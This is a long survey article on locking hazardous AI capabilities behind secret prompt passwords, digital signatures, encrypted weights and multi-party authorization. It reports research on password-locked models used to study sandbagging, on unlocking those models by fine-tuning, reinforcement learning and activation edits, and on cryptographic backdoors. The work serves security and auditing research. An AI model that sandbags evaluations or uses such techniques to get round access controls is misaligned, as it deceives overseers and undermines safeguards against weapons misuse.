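# Locking Dangerous AI Capabilities Behind Cryptographic Keys and Multi-Party Authorization

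## What it means to lock a capability

A locked capability is something an AI model does only after someone supplies a key or a permission. A locked model might write ordinary code and answer school biology questions for everyone, but help with advanced virology only if the user has a password, a signed credential or the consent of several officials. Researchers have proposed locks that use secret phrases in the prompt, digital signatures, rearranged or detachable parts of the model, special hardware, and identity checks on the developer's servers. The work draws on cryptography and machine learning, and people in those two fields mean different things by "secure".

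The reason for locking a capability is that it is dual-use. Much of what a vaccine maker has to know would also help someone making a biological weapon, and a person who can find flaws in software can either patch them or exploit them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an all-or-nothing choice in which developers either give everyone the skill and accept the misuse, or withhold it from everyone and lose the benefit. Models already have some of these skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons.

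Reading the request more carefully does not get a developer out of this. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. A question about how the immune system recognises a virus is routine for a vaccine researcher, and it could equally be one small piece of a harmful project. A filter that judges only the text has to draw a line somewhere, and wherever the line falls it turns away some legitimate users and lets some harmful requests through. Models trained to refuse have the same trouble, since they infer the user's purpose from words that the user is free to invent. Wybitul's answer is to check facts about the person, such as an institutional affiliation. (The title is more confident than the paper, which leaves open who would do the checking and which topics would need it.)

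The principle of least privilege, a long-standing idea in computer security, holds that each user should have only the permissions their task requires. AI services mostly do not apply this principle to the model itself. *No More, No Less* (2026) observes that the large firms give every user the same base model. According to Roland and colleagues, the ideal alternative would be to train a separate model for each group of users, leaving out of the training data any sensitive material that group should not have. That would require a full training run per group, which nobody can afford at the scale of the leading models. A lock aims to give the effect of several models for roughly the cost of training one.

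### Possessing a capability and exhibiting it

In this literature, a capability is the ability to perform a particular kind of task. This informal definition hides a distinction that matters a great deal for locks, between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines both terms. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for at least one reasonable prompt, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the skill. In the paper's example, where the task is to translate single French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

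A hidden capability falls between the two. Some prompt would bring it out, but the developer or auditor does not know which one. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a capability. Showing that a model lacks a capability is hard because the right prompt may not have been tried yet. Greenblatt and colleagues also note a limit of their definition, which covers what a person could extract by prompting the model but not by training it further.

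Many locks leave a capability in the model, because authorized users need it, and prevent everyone else from using it. Other locks remove the capability before an unauthorized user reaches the model. The two can look the same from the outside. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) distinguishes them by calling a mechanism a gate if it removes the capability and a filter if it withholds the output but leaves the capability intact.

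Their test limits two scores relative to α, the score that pure guessing would earn on some subject, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. The model's own answers must score no more than α + ε, for some small ε. The best probe of a stated type must score no more than α + δ, where a probe is a simple classifier trained to read the answer off the model's internal state. If a model answers 26% of the questions correctly while a probe recovers 60%, then ε is 1 point and δ is 35 points. Vanagas and colleagues call the 34-point difference the masking gap, which measures how much knowledge remains in the model but doesn't appear in its answers. A score far below 25% would also be suspicious, because avoiding the right answer that reliably requires identifying it first.

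### Where a lock can sit

Where a lock can go depends on how models are built. A model's weights are the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model to change its behaviour without changing the original weights. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download the weights and cannot recall them, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's disks. Distillation trains a second model to imitate the outputs of a first, which transfers abilities without requiring access to the first model's weights.

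The simplest place for a lock is the prompt. The developer trains the model to answer well if the prompt contains a secret phrase, and otherwise to answer badly or not at all. Everything about the model except the phrase can be public.

A lock can also be built into a model's weights. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose a key that consists of instructions for rearranging a small share of the published weights. The same file then computes something different for a user who has the key. Other designers put the sensitive skill in an adapter or detachable module that only approved users receive. El Feghali and colleagues object that this approach partly defeats the purpose of an open release, because some of the learned weights must stay private, and that delivering those weights securely gets harder as the number of models and access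 levels grows.

To lock a capability in hardware, the developer ships the model encrypted, and a chip gets the decryption key only after certain checks. To lock it in the service around the model, the developer keeps the weights private and checks who is making a request before deciding whether to answer.

The choice determines how much the developer has to withhold. The developer withholds one phrase with a prompt lock, a set of weights with a detachable module, a decryption key with encrypted hardware, and the entire model with a hosted service. Outsiders generally have less to work with when the developer withholds more, but users also lose what they want from open weights, such as running the model on their own machines with their own private data.

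### Four adversaries

Whether a lock holds depends on how much access the attacker has. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides outside testers' access into three levels, which also describe attackers well. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals or the ability to fine-tune on one's own data. White-box access is full access to the system.

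A user with black-box access is the weakest adversary and by far the most common. Such a user can guess passwords, write prompts meant to get past the safeguards (jailbreaks), or break a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces. If the service answers, the user can save the answers and train another model on them. The developer sees all of this traffic and can close the account.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model by uploading training examples, then use the result on the developer's servers. This lets the customer change the weights without seeing them. The developer can still inspect the examples, refuse the job or test the new model before the customer can use it.

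None of these people are watching an adversary who holds the full weights. Whether the weights were released openly or stolen makes little difference to the lock. The adversary can read every number, delete any filter that ran alongside the model, and fine-tune for as long as the money lasts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make the job onerous. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

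An insider is an employee who can already access the weights, a person who holds a key or approves requests, or someone who has taken over such a person's account. Insiders may not need to attack anything, because strong cryptography does not stop them from using a key the organisation gave them.

Authorized users can share their access, so if one customer may ask about chemistry and another about virology, together they can get answers about both. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require a system to be secure against any group of users likely to cooperate, which is a harder standard than checking each account alone. They also state that their own guarantees cover only people who send queries, not anyone who can change the weights. Any claim that a lock "works" should similarly specify whom it works against.

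### What the cryptographic tools promise

Encryption turns information into a form that only someone with the right decryption key can read. Encrypting a file of model weights protects it in storage and transport, because a thief who copies the file without the key cannot use it. To run the model in the ordinary way, a machine has to decrypt the weights, and from then on their secrecy depends on that machine. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted data, but it is a separate and more demanding technology. Encryption also does not restrict what an authorized recipient does with the contents.

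A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not conceal the message or show that the signer was honest or acted freely. A recorded signature also remains valid when somebody sends it again, so a careful system asks the signer to sign a fresh random number each time. A more basic limitation for locks is that a signature has no effect until software checks it and acts on the result.

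Threshold schemes address the danger of having one key holder. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US standards agency, describes a single party with access to a key as a point of failure for secrecy, correctness and availability. In a threshold scheme, several parties each hold a share of the key, a technique called secret sharing, and sign or decrypt jointly without ever assembling the key in one place. If the threshold is three out of five, two corrupt parties cannot use the key on their own, but three can do whatever it allows, and three absent parties can block everyone. The scheme can check that enough parties took part, but not whether they looked at the request, understood it or all work for the same boss.

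Remote attestation is a way to check what software is running on another computer. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, describes the steps. The remote device, called the attester, measures its own software and signs the measurements. A verifier compares them with the values it expects and checks the signature against keys that the manufacturer vouches for. A third party then relies on the result to decide whether to release something to the device. In one of the paper's examples, a company releases an AI model, or the key to an encrypted one, only to a device that has passed. The model would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot access.

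Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge several limits of attestation. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer. Someone with physical possession of a device can mount attacks that a remote attacker cannot. The device's state may change just after the check. A manufacturer's word that a device is genuine does not show that its owner should have access. One could add that attestation identifies the software but does not show whether it is safe.

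### The key and the routes around it

All four tools rely on a secret that is infeasible to guess. Brandão and Peralta ask for a strength of about 128 bits. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine trying a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

That number protects a capability only if there is no way to use the capability without the key. If a developer locks a model with a random 128-bit password in the prompt, nobody will ever guess it, but the skill is in the weights whether or not the password is in the prompt. El Feghali and colleagues explain that an adversary who can fine-tune the model can therefore train it to show the locked behaviour without learning the password. A signature check has the same kind of weakness when the adversary runs the software, since deleting the check is much easier than forging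 the signature.

Encrypted weights come closest to the ideal, because an outsider who has only the encrypted file can't recover the weights without the key. Attackers can still try to copy the decrypted weights from the machine's memory, go through an insider, or train another model on the unlocked model's answers. Locks that rearrange weights are harder to judge. There are too many possible rearrangements to guess blindly, but that may not stop an attacker who studies the published weights for clues, and El Feghali and colleagues state that they have no cryptographic proof of security for their scheme.

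A lock is only as strong as the easiest way to reach the capability, and the length of the key determines the difficulty of only one of those ways. No lock can make the capability harder to obtain than teaching a model the subject from scratch, which anyone with enough data and computing power can do. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery under heavy enough training even in models that never saw the sensitive material. When a fine-tuned model starts answering virology questions, it can be difficult to tell whether the training uncovered old knowledge or added new knowledge. The most informative comparison for a lock under fine-tuning is therefore a model that never learned the subject. If the locked model regains the skill much faster than that model learns it, the knowledge was still there and the attacker has found a way to it without the key.

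## Passwords in the prompt

A password-locked model uses the simplest kind of lock, a secret phrase in the prompt. Training alone creates the lock, so no separate program checks the phrase, and the model's files contain only ordinary weights.

Researchers first built such models to study sandbagging rather than to control access. A sandbagging model scores lower on a safety test than it could, either because its developer trained it to or because the model itself is trying to look weak. To learn whether testers would catch this, a researcher needs a model with a hidden skill of known size. *Password-locked models*, an early post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed using a password to make one. Greenblatt and colleagues then ran a full set of experiments in 2024, taking the role of an honest auditor who lacks the password. The more easily they could unlock a model, the better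 the result was for auditing and the worse it was for access control.

### Training a model to hold back

The recipe needs two sources of answers to the same problems, one good and one poor. Greenblatt and colleagues call them the strong policy and the weak policy, where a policy is anything that turns a prompt into an answer. For their coding task, the strong policy was a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters, which they had trained further on GPT-4's solutions. The weak policy was Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, which they trained to imitate the strong one. As they intended, it did this badly, producing answers that look like real attempts but are mostly wrong. Without this training, the small model often made no meaningful attempt.

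The training set for the lock combines the two:

D = {(x, y) : x ∼ P, y ∼ W(x)} ∪ {(k + x + k, y) : x ∼ P, y ∼ S(x)}

Here P is the pool of problems, x is one problem, and y is the answer that the model learns to give. W is the weak policy, S is the strong policy, and k is the password. The training data pairs each problem on its own with a weak answer, and the same problem with the password before and after it with a strong answer. The model learns by ordinary next-word prediction, and only the words of the answer count towards the error. The model to be locked starts from the same base as the strong policy, so it has the capacity to learn the strong answers.

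A model trained only on this set might learn too broad a rule, such as answering well whenever an odd sentence surrounds the problem. To prevent that, Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password into 80% of the weak examples, such as a chess move, a random string or a remark about swordfish. The real password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", though they found that the choice of phrase made very little difference.

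The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. In one variation, which was as easy to unlock as the others, the model gave strong answers to maths problems in English and weak ones to problems in Spanish with plain-text notation.

### Unlocking by example

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the skill without the password, mainly by fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. They used separate sets of problems for locking, unlocking and final scoring, so a model could not raise its score by memorising answers.

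| Task | Problems | Locked model | Source of weak answers | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek coding model, 7B | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Mathematics with worked solutions | 12,500 | DeepSeek maths model, 7B | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek coding model, 7B | Pythia-1B | Often one, but a gap remained |
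| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations, probably because a single-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. The remaining gap on the third task seems to be there because the demonstrations were worse than the answers the locked model could give with its password. The gap closed when the team used answers from the strong policy instead. A typical fine-tuning run on the long-answer tasks took about one hour on one high-end graphics processor.

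The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password, however many examples they saw. Training on the weak policy's own answers also raised scores a little on two of the four tasks. The team couldn't fully explain this effect and could remove it only for the multiple-choice lock.

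The most damaging result for access control is that fine-tuning a locked model on one subject can unlock others. The team locked a model across several subjects, fine-tuned it on demonstrations from one, and tested it on the rest. Skill usually returned about as well as if the demonstrations had covered every subject, although results on the exam questions varied somewhat. Unlocking also spread between coding and mathematics in a model locked on both, and between subjects that each had their own password. If a developer sold a chemistry password to one customer and a virology password to another, either customer may be able to unlock both subjects by fine-tuning on examples from one. Separate passwords also made the locks worse, since those models performed better than they should without the password and less well with it.

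Later work found the same thing on questions closer to the real concern. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) edited a locked model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights. An edit fitted on grade-school science questions also brought back locked answers to hazardous biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that researchers use as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. So someone trying to open such a lock may not need any examples of the dangerous material.

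### Unlocking by trial and error

An outsider who has no good answers for the model to copy may still be able to recognise one, for instance by running a program to see if it works. They can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each time having the locked model write 640 answers and training it on the best 64.

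This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining faults. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was copying Pythia-1B, which almost never solves the problems, so training had almost no successes to reinforce. The method had the same problem with a model locked to produce random text. Providing a few demonstrations of middling quality beforehand helped a good deal.

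The earlier *Password-locked models* post reported the same obstacle with a simple task. Its author trained four small models to add one-digit numbers correctly when there were six or fewer, and to leave out the later numbers in longer sums unless the password was present. Reinforcement learning barely improved any of the four models' answers to the longer sums, though the author thought more training time and expertise might have worked.

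The contrast between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning also holds for newer models. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning failed to recover the coding skill of a strongly locked Qwen3-14B, while about 100 steps of fine-tuning on correct answers from a smaller model restored it fully. A designer can therefore make the skill harder to recover through reinforcement learning by making the model's answers without the password worse, but this does little to stop someone who has correct answers to train on.

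All of these locks were added to a finished model by fine-tuning, which is known to make fairly shallow changes. Perhaps a model that was locked from the start would be harder to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models of 18 million parameters, trained to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others trained on the locked data from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same degree, though the total was still small. Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for a large language model, since the team could not afford to train one from scratch.

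### Versions meant for access control

Other researchers wanted a product. *Secure Your Model* (Tang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting a model's owner against theft and unauthorized use with a "key prompt", without which the whole model refuses to work. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), named after the command that gives a computer user an administrator's powers, locked only one area of knowledge. SudoLM's key is a string of ten random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), which the user places in the system prompt, before any question.

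SudoLM's training differs from the recipe above because its locked behaviour is a refusal. It uses direct preference optimization, a method that shows the model two answers to a prompt and teaches it to favour one. For a prompt q, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the training minimises

L = −log σ( β log [f(a | q) / f₀(a | q)] − β log [f(b | q) / f₀(b | q)] )

where f(a | q) is the probability that the model gives to answer a, f₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy from before the training, β is a scaling constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from b to a. If q is a medical question with the key in front, a is the full answer and b is a refusal. Without the key the two swap places.

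Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the medical lock had almost no effect on answer quality. A GPT-4 grader gave the Llama 3 model's answers 92.5 when the key was supplied, against 91.8 for a model with the same medical training but no lock. The locked model's score on general exam questions fell from 65.2% to 63.9%, and most of that drop also appeared in the model without a lock. All three models chose correctly between answering and refusing in at least 99.7% of the medical test cases.

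In a second, harder test, the team taught the models facts about 200 invented authors and then locked the facts about 20 of them. Overall accuracy was still 95 to 98%, but this overstates how well the lock worked, because only about one question in eleven called for a refusal. The published precision and recall are consistent with a test of 4,400 questions, including 400 about locked authors asked without the key. If so, the smaller Llama 2 model answered about 69 of those 400 anyway, or 17%, the Llama 3 model about 43, and the larger Llama 2 model only about five. A broad topic such as medicine seems easier to lock than particular facts that resemble unlocked ones.

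Liu and colleagues tried thirty random wrong keys, ten at each of three lengths. None worked, and they concluded that the model requires an exact match, but thirty random strings are weak evidence for that. Llama 2 has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token keys, more than there are 128-bit keys, so nobody will find the right one by luck. Nearly correct keys and prompts designed to unlock the model without the key are more worrying, and the paper reports no tests of either, or of fine-tuning.

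Two later designs allow several keys. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) gives separate keys to general, coding and mathematical users, and trains the model to print a one-line block notice for everyone else. It also scrambles the model's internal state using a secret on the server, and assumes that attackers can send any prompt but don't control that secret. The paper describes the result as "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content", which is a fair description of all the methods in this group. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses a token in the prompt to select the adapter that holds some private knowledge. A wrong or missing token selects a different adapter, trained to remove personal details from the answer.

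### Circuit breakers and recent tests

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried to build a stronger lock for *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of methods for bringing out models' hidden skills. They added circuit-breaking to password-locked models. This technique, first developed to stop models from completing harmful requests, trains a model so that unwanted prompts produce useless internal activity. Here, the unwanted prompts were those without the password.

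According to Le and colleagues' summary of that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden skills, although only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning to anyone who evaluates models.

Le and colleagues then repeated the test on eleven password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how much of the gap between the locked score and the score with the password each method closed. Fine-tuning closed between 90% and 103% of it, and the largest models were no harder to unlock than the smallest. Adding random noise to the weights, which earlier researchers had suggested as an easy way to expose sandbagging, closed almost none. The team's own edits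 to the models' internal activity closed 94% to 101%, so steering had failed earlier because of the kind of edit used. Unlike fine-tuning, these edits needed the password, because they relied on a few recordings of the unlocked model. A version that did not use the password closed only about 28% of the gap on hazardous questions.

Circuit-breaking did much better. On circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built, neither their edits nor fine-tuning closed more than 19% of the gap. The capability was still present, though, or in their words "gated, not destroyed". With the password, accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the original, and switching off the extra weights that did the rerouting brought back the plain lock.

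They also found that a multiple-choice score can overstate what an intruder would get in practice. On a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the edits seemed to close 89% of the gap when the test measured only which answer letter the model preferred. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share fell to 35%.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested the released models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* and got more mixed results. Their figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs for the methods that change weights. Guessing among four options would score 25%.

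| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, instruct model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
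| Training small adjustments to selected parts | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

On the plain password locks, prompting alone beat every other method with the base model and came within two points of the best method with the instruct model. It recovered more of the locked capability than ordinary fine-tuning did, and it requires no access to the weights, only the ability to send text and perhaps to begin the reply. Scores of 16 to 18% suggest that the model could still identify many right answers and was avoiding them.

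The weak fine-tuning results can be reconciled with the earlier studies. Niyigaba and colleagues used few demonstrations, drew them from general exam questions, and tested on multiple choice, the format in which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations. Results also varied widely from run to run. The last row shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which trains far fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning and had no access to the password. It recovered most of the suppressed skill on both plain locks.

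The circuit-broken columns are harder to reconcile with the 19% that Le and colleagues found. The instruct model resisted nearly everything, while the base model gave way to both fine-tuning and a simple prompt. The two teams tested different models and scored them differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. At the least, circuit-breaking is unreliable, since the same procedure protected one version of a Mistral model far better than another.

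### Why the weights are enough

A model trained on the set D has to learn how to solve the problems and when to use that ability. The ability requires a lot of machinery, most of which existed before the locking began, while a single yes-or-no condition is enough to control when the model uses it. The password affects only that condition, so fine-tuning can unlock the model by removing the condition and leaving the ability intact.

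The small number of demonstrations is the best evidence for this account. One worked solution can't teach a model to program in C++, so a model that programs well after seeing one must already have had the ability. A password lock is a filter by the test that Vanagas and colleagues proposed for telling gates from filters.

Le and colleagues found a direction in a locked model's internal activity that separated prompts with the password from prompts without it. As they moved the activity along this direction, accuracy behaved like a switch, staying at the locked level for a while and then jumping. The same direction worked for different subjects and encoded that the model was withholding an answer, regardless of the topic. This may explain why unlocking spreads across subjects.

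The switch also differs from the password check on a computer account, which accepts one exact string and rejects every other. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers with full access to a model inserted internal states recorded from runs with various passwords. States from a wrong password restored the skill as completely as those from the right one, and states from part of a password restored part of the skill. Because the researchers inserted these states directly, the result doesn't show that a wrong password typed into the prompt would work. But keeping the password secret offers little protection against someone who can alter the model's internal states.

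The numbers above describe simple locks on open models of modest size, and a more determined designer could make the locks harder to open. Greenblatt and colleagues write that they "did not put any special effort into making them resistant to jailbreaking", and they did not use training designed to withstand fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, warns that password-locked models may be easier to open than models that underperform for their own reasons. The circuit-broken models are the main published attempt at a stronger lock, and their results were uneven. A lock that resists adversarial prompts would not necessarily resist fine-tuning, and so far even resistance to prompts is in doubt. According to Le and colleagues, the 2025 paper on a system called Locket found that earlier locks resist such prompts only weakly.

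The remaining case is a hosted service, where users can only send prompts. There, a few lines of ordinary code could do the job of a trained password by checking the user's credentials and passing the question to a full or a restricted model. The code would accept only the exact credential, and the developer could change it in a minute. Liu and colleagues argue for the trained password because separate models for each group of users are expensive to train and maintain, and because a filter placed after a single model may discard a whole answer when only part of it draws on restricted knowledge. A model that has learned the rule can still answer the permitted part. These advantages may justify a less exact check where one wrong answer would do little harm, but the case looks weak for weapons-related knowledge.

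The password is also a shared secret that each user has to type in. Liu and colleagues say their system is limited by its fixed key and by having only two levels of access, and they warn that a leaked key would expose everything it protects. A hosted service can retrain the model with a new key or block the old one before it reaches the model. Neither step helps after an open release, because every downloaded copy will still accept the old password.

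## Digital signatures as the trigger

A password-locked model has to contain something that recognises the password, which gives anyone who studies the model a way in. With a digital signature, the user keeps the private key, and the model or the software wrapped around it holds only the public key. The public key can only check signatures, so someone who copies the entire model still can't create one.

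A signature on one request can't authorize a different one, provided that the signed message covers the whole request, whereas a password also unlocks whatever the user asks next. If every user has a separate key pair, the developer can cancel one user's key without affecting the others.

### What the mathematics guarantees

The idea comes from research on attacking machine learning models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. A dishonest firm could deliver an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a special input switches on, and then sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval. The researchers asked whether the bank could ever detect the backdoor.

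In their signature version, part of every input can serve as a message and part as a signature. Let h be the honest model, vk the public verification key, w the ordinary content of the input, y the output that the key holder wants, and s the signature. The altered model h′ then gives

h′(w, y, s) = y, if s is a valid signature on (w, y) under vk

h′(w, y, s) = h(w, y, s), otherwise

The key holder can set the output for any input by changing at most n + 1 bits of that input, where n is the length of a signature. Everyone else gets the honest model's answers.

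Goldwasser and colleagues define two properties that such a trigger can have. It is black-box undetectable if nobody who merely sends inputs can tell h′ from h. Formally, every testing algorithm A that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time must satisfy

| Pr[A answers "altered" when querying h′] − Pr[A answers "altered" when querying h] | ≤ negl(n)

where negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. White-box undetectability sets the same limit for a tester who has the entire model, including every weight.

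A trigger is non-replicable if seeing working examples does not help anyone make new ones. The definition compares an adversary who has only the model with one who can also ask the key holder for triggers on many inputs of its choice. The second must have at most a negligibly better chance of producing a fresh trigger. The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers have natural weak spots, where a tiny change to the input flips the answer without any key.

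The signature version is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist. In such a scheme, an adversary who has seen signatures on any messages it chooses still cannot produce a new valid pair of message and signature. These schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption much of modern cryptography already relies on. The proof is that a tester would have to forge a signature to find a difference between h and h′, and an observer would have to forge one to make a new trigger.

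Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the signature with a fixed secret pattern, much like a password. An ordinary input matches the pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so nobody is likely to trigger it by accident. But someone who reads the network, or collects enough examples, can learn to trigger it at will.

The signature version's guarantee is weaker if the tester can inspect the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that the tester may then see that the model contains a signature check, but the tester still can't find a single input on which h and h′ differ. A separate construction is white-box undetectable, meaning that even inspecting the model doesn't reveal the backdoor, but it covers only certain simple networks and relies on some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve. Anyone who sees one of its working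 triggers can also easily make others. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended such triggers to language models and combined white-box undetectability with non-replicability, under a stronger cryptographic assumption.

Of the two properties, an access lock needs only non-replicability, which means that intercepting a thousand approved requests does not help an outsider approve one of their own. An honest owner does not need undetectability, because they can announce that the model has a lock.

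### Why examples cannot teach the check

A model can learn a password lock from training examples alone, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on teaching it to recognise signatures the same way. If a check enters a model only through labelled examples, anyone with an equally large set of examples can run the same training procedure and recognise triggers about as well as the original model. A check too scrambled to learn from examples can't be installed this way.

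Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input x was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and w was a secret list of 16 multipliers. An input counted as a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

In the easy version, all but one of the multipliers were zero, so the check depended on a single secret position. In the hard version, all 16 were random. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the models applied the easy check with 86 to 94% accuracy, and a second set of models, trained to reconstruct the check, reached 85 to 93%. On the hard check, both groups scored about chance, between 48 and 51%. The first group had classified 82 to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule.

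Reconstructing the check would not break a signature lock, because the check is already public. But ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce the check in the first place. Verifying a real signature takes exact arithmetic on very long numbers, which looks far more like Kaneko's hard case than the easy one. A designer would have to write the check directly into the weights or run it as separate software. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor relies on some method other than training on labelled examples.

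### A signature check beside an image classifier

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, ran the check as separate software and used it for the owner's benefit. One of their designs authenticates the users of an image classifier. A user submits a batch of images with a private signing key. The system converts a small patch of the first image into a message and signs it with that key, and a verifier checks the signature against the public key it holds. If the signature is valid, the user receives the classifier's real predictions for the batch. Otherwise, the system swaps the top class's score with that of a class picked more or less at random, and the user receives what Ngo and colleagues call "garbage".

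They tested the design with ResNet-18, a fairly small neural network, on two standard image datasets. The last column gives the score expected from guessing.

| Image collection | Classes | Accuracy with valid key | Accuracy without it | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.26% | 9.91% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 80.11% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

Authorized users lose no accuracy, because the verifier runs beside the network and leaves its weights unchanged. Unauthorized users get accuracy no better than chance, which is the best a lock can achieve on that measure. However, the classifier still computes its usual answer for unauthorized users before the system spoils it. In Vanagas and colleagues' terms, this makes the system a filter rather than a gate. The swap leaves all the other scores in place, so a service that returned the full list could reveal some of what the classifier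 had computed. Ngo and colleagues measured only whether the top class was correct.

A more serious weakness is that users hand over their private keys. Whoever runs the service, or breaks into it, can copy the key, which removes much of the advantage over a password. Users could instead sign on their own machines and send only the signature, but someone who recorded the signature could reuse it. The signed message covers a patch of one image, so the signature would remain valid for a new batch that began with the same image. The usual precaution is to have the user sign a fresh random number, which the protocol does not do.

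Ngo and colleagues timed only an attack they had built first, not the authentication protocol. In the attack, the system has to extract a signature from the pixels of an image. With Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, this took up to 25.8 times longer than classifying an ImageNet picture. Dilithium2 signatures are 2,420 bytes long, against 64 bytes for Ed25519, an older scheme they also tried. The authentication protocol has no hidden signature to extract, so it should be much faster. The attack's relative slowdown also shrank as the networks got larger, and a language model does far more computation per answer than any of these classifiers.

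The formal proofs are narrower than the range of designs. The lemmas on undetectability and on surviving changes to the classifier concern a watermark, which lets an owner prove that a copied model is theirs. The argument for authentication is simply that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. All of these protocols assume an adversary with black-box access, which Ngo and colleagues name as a limitation.

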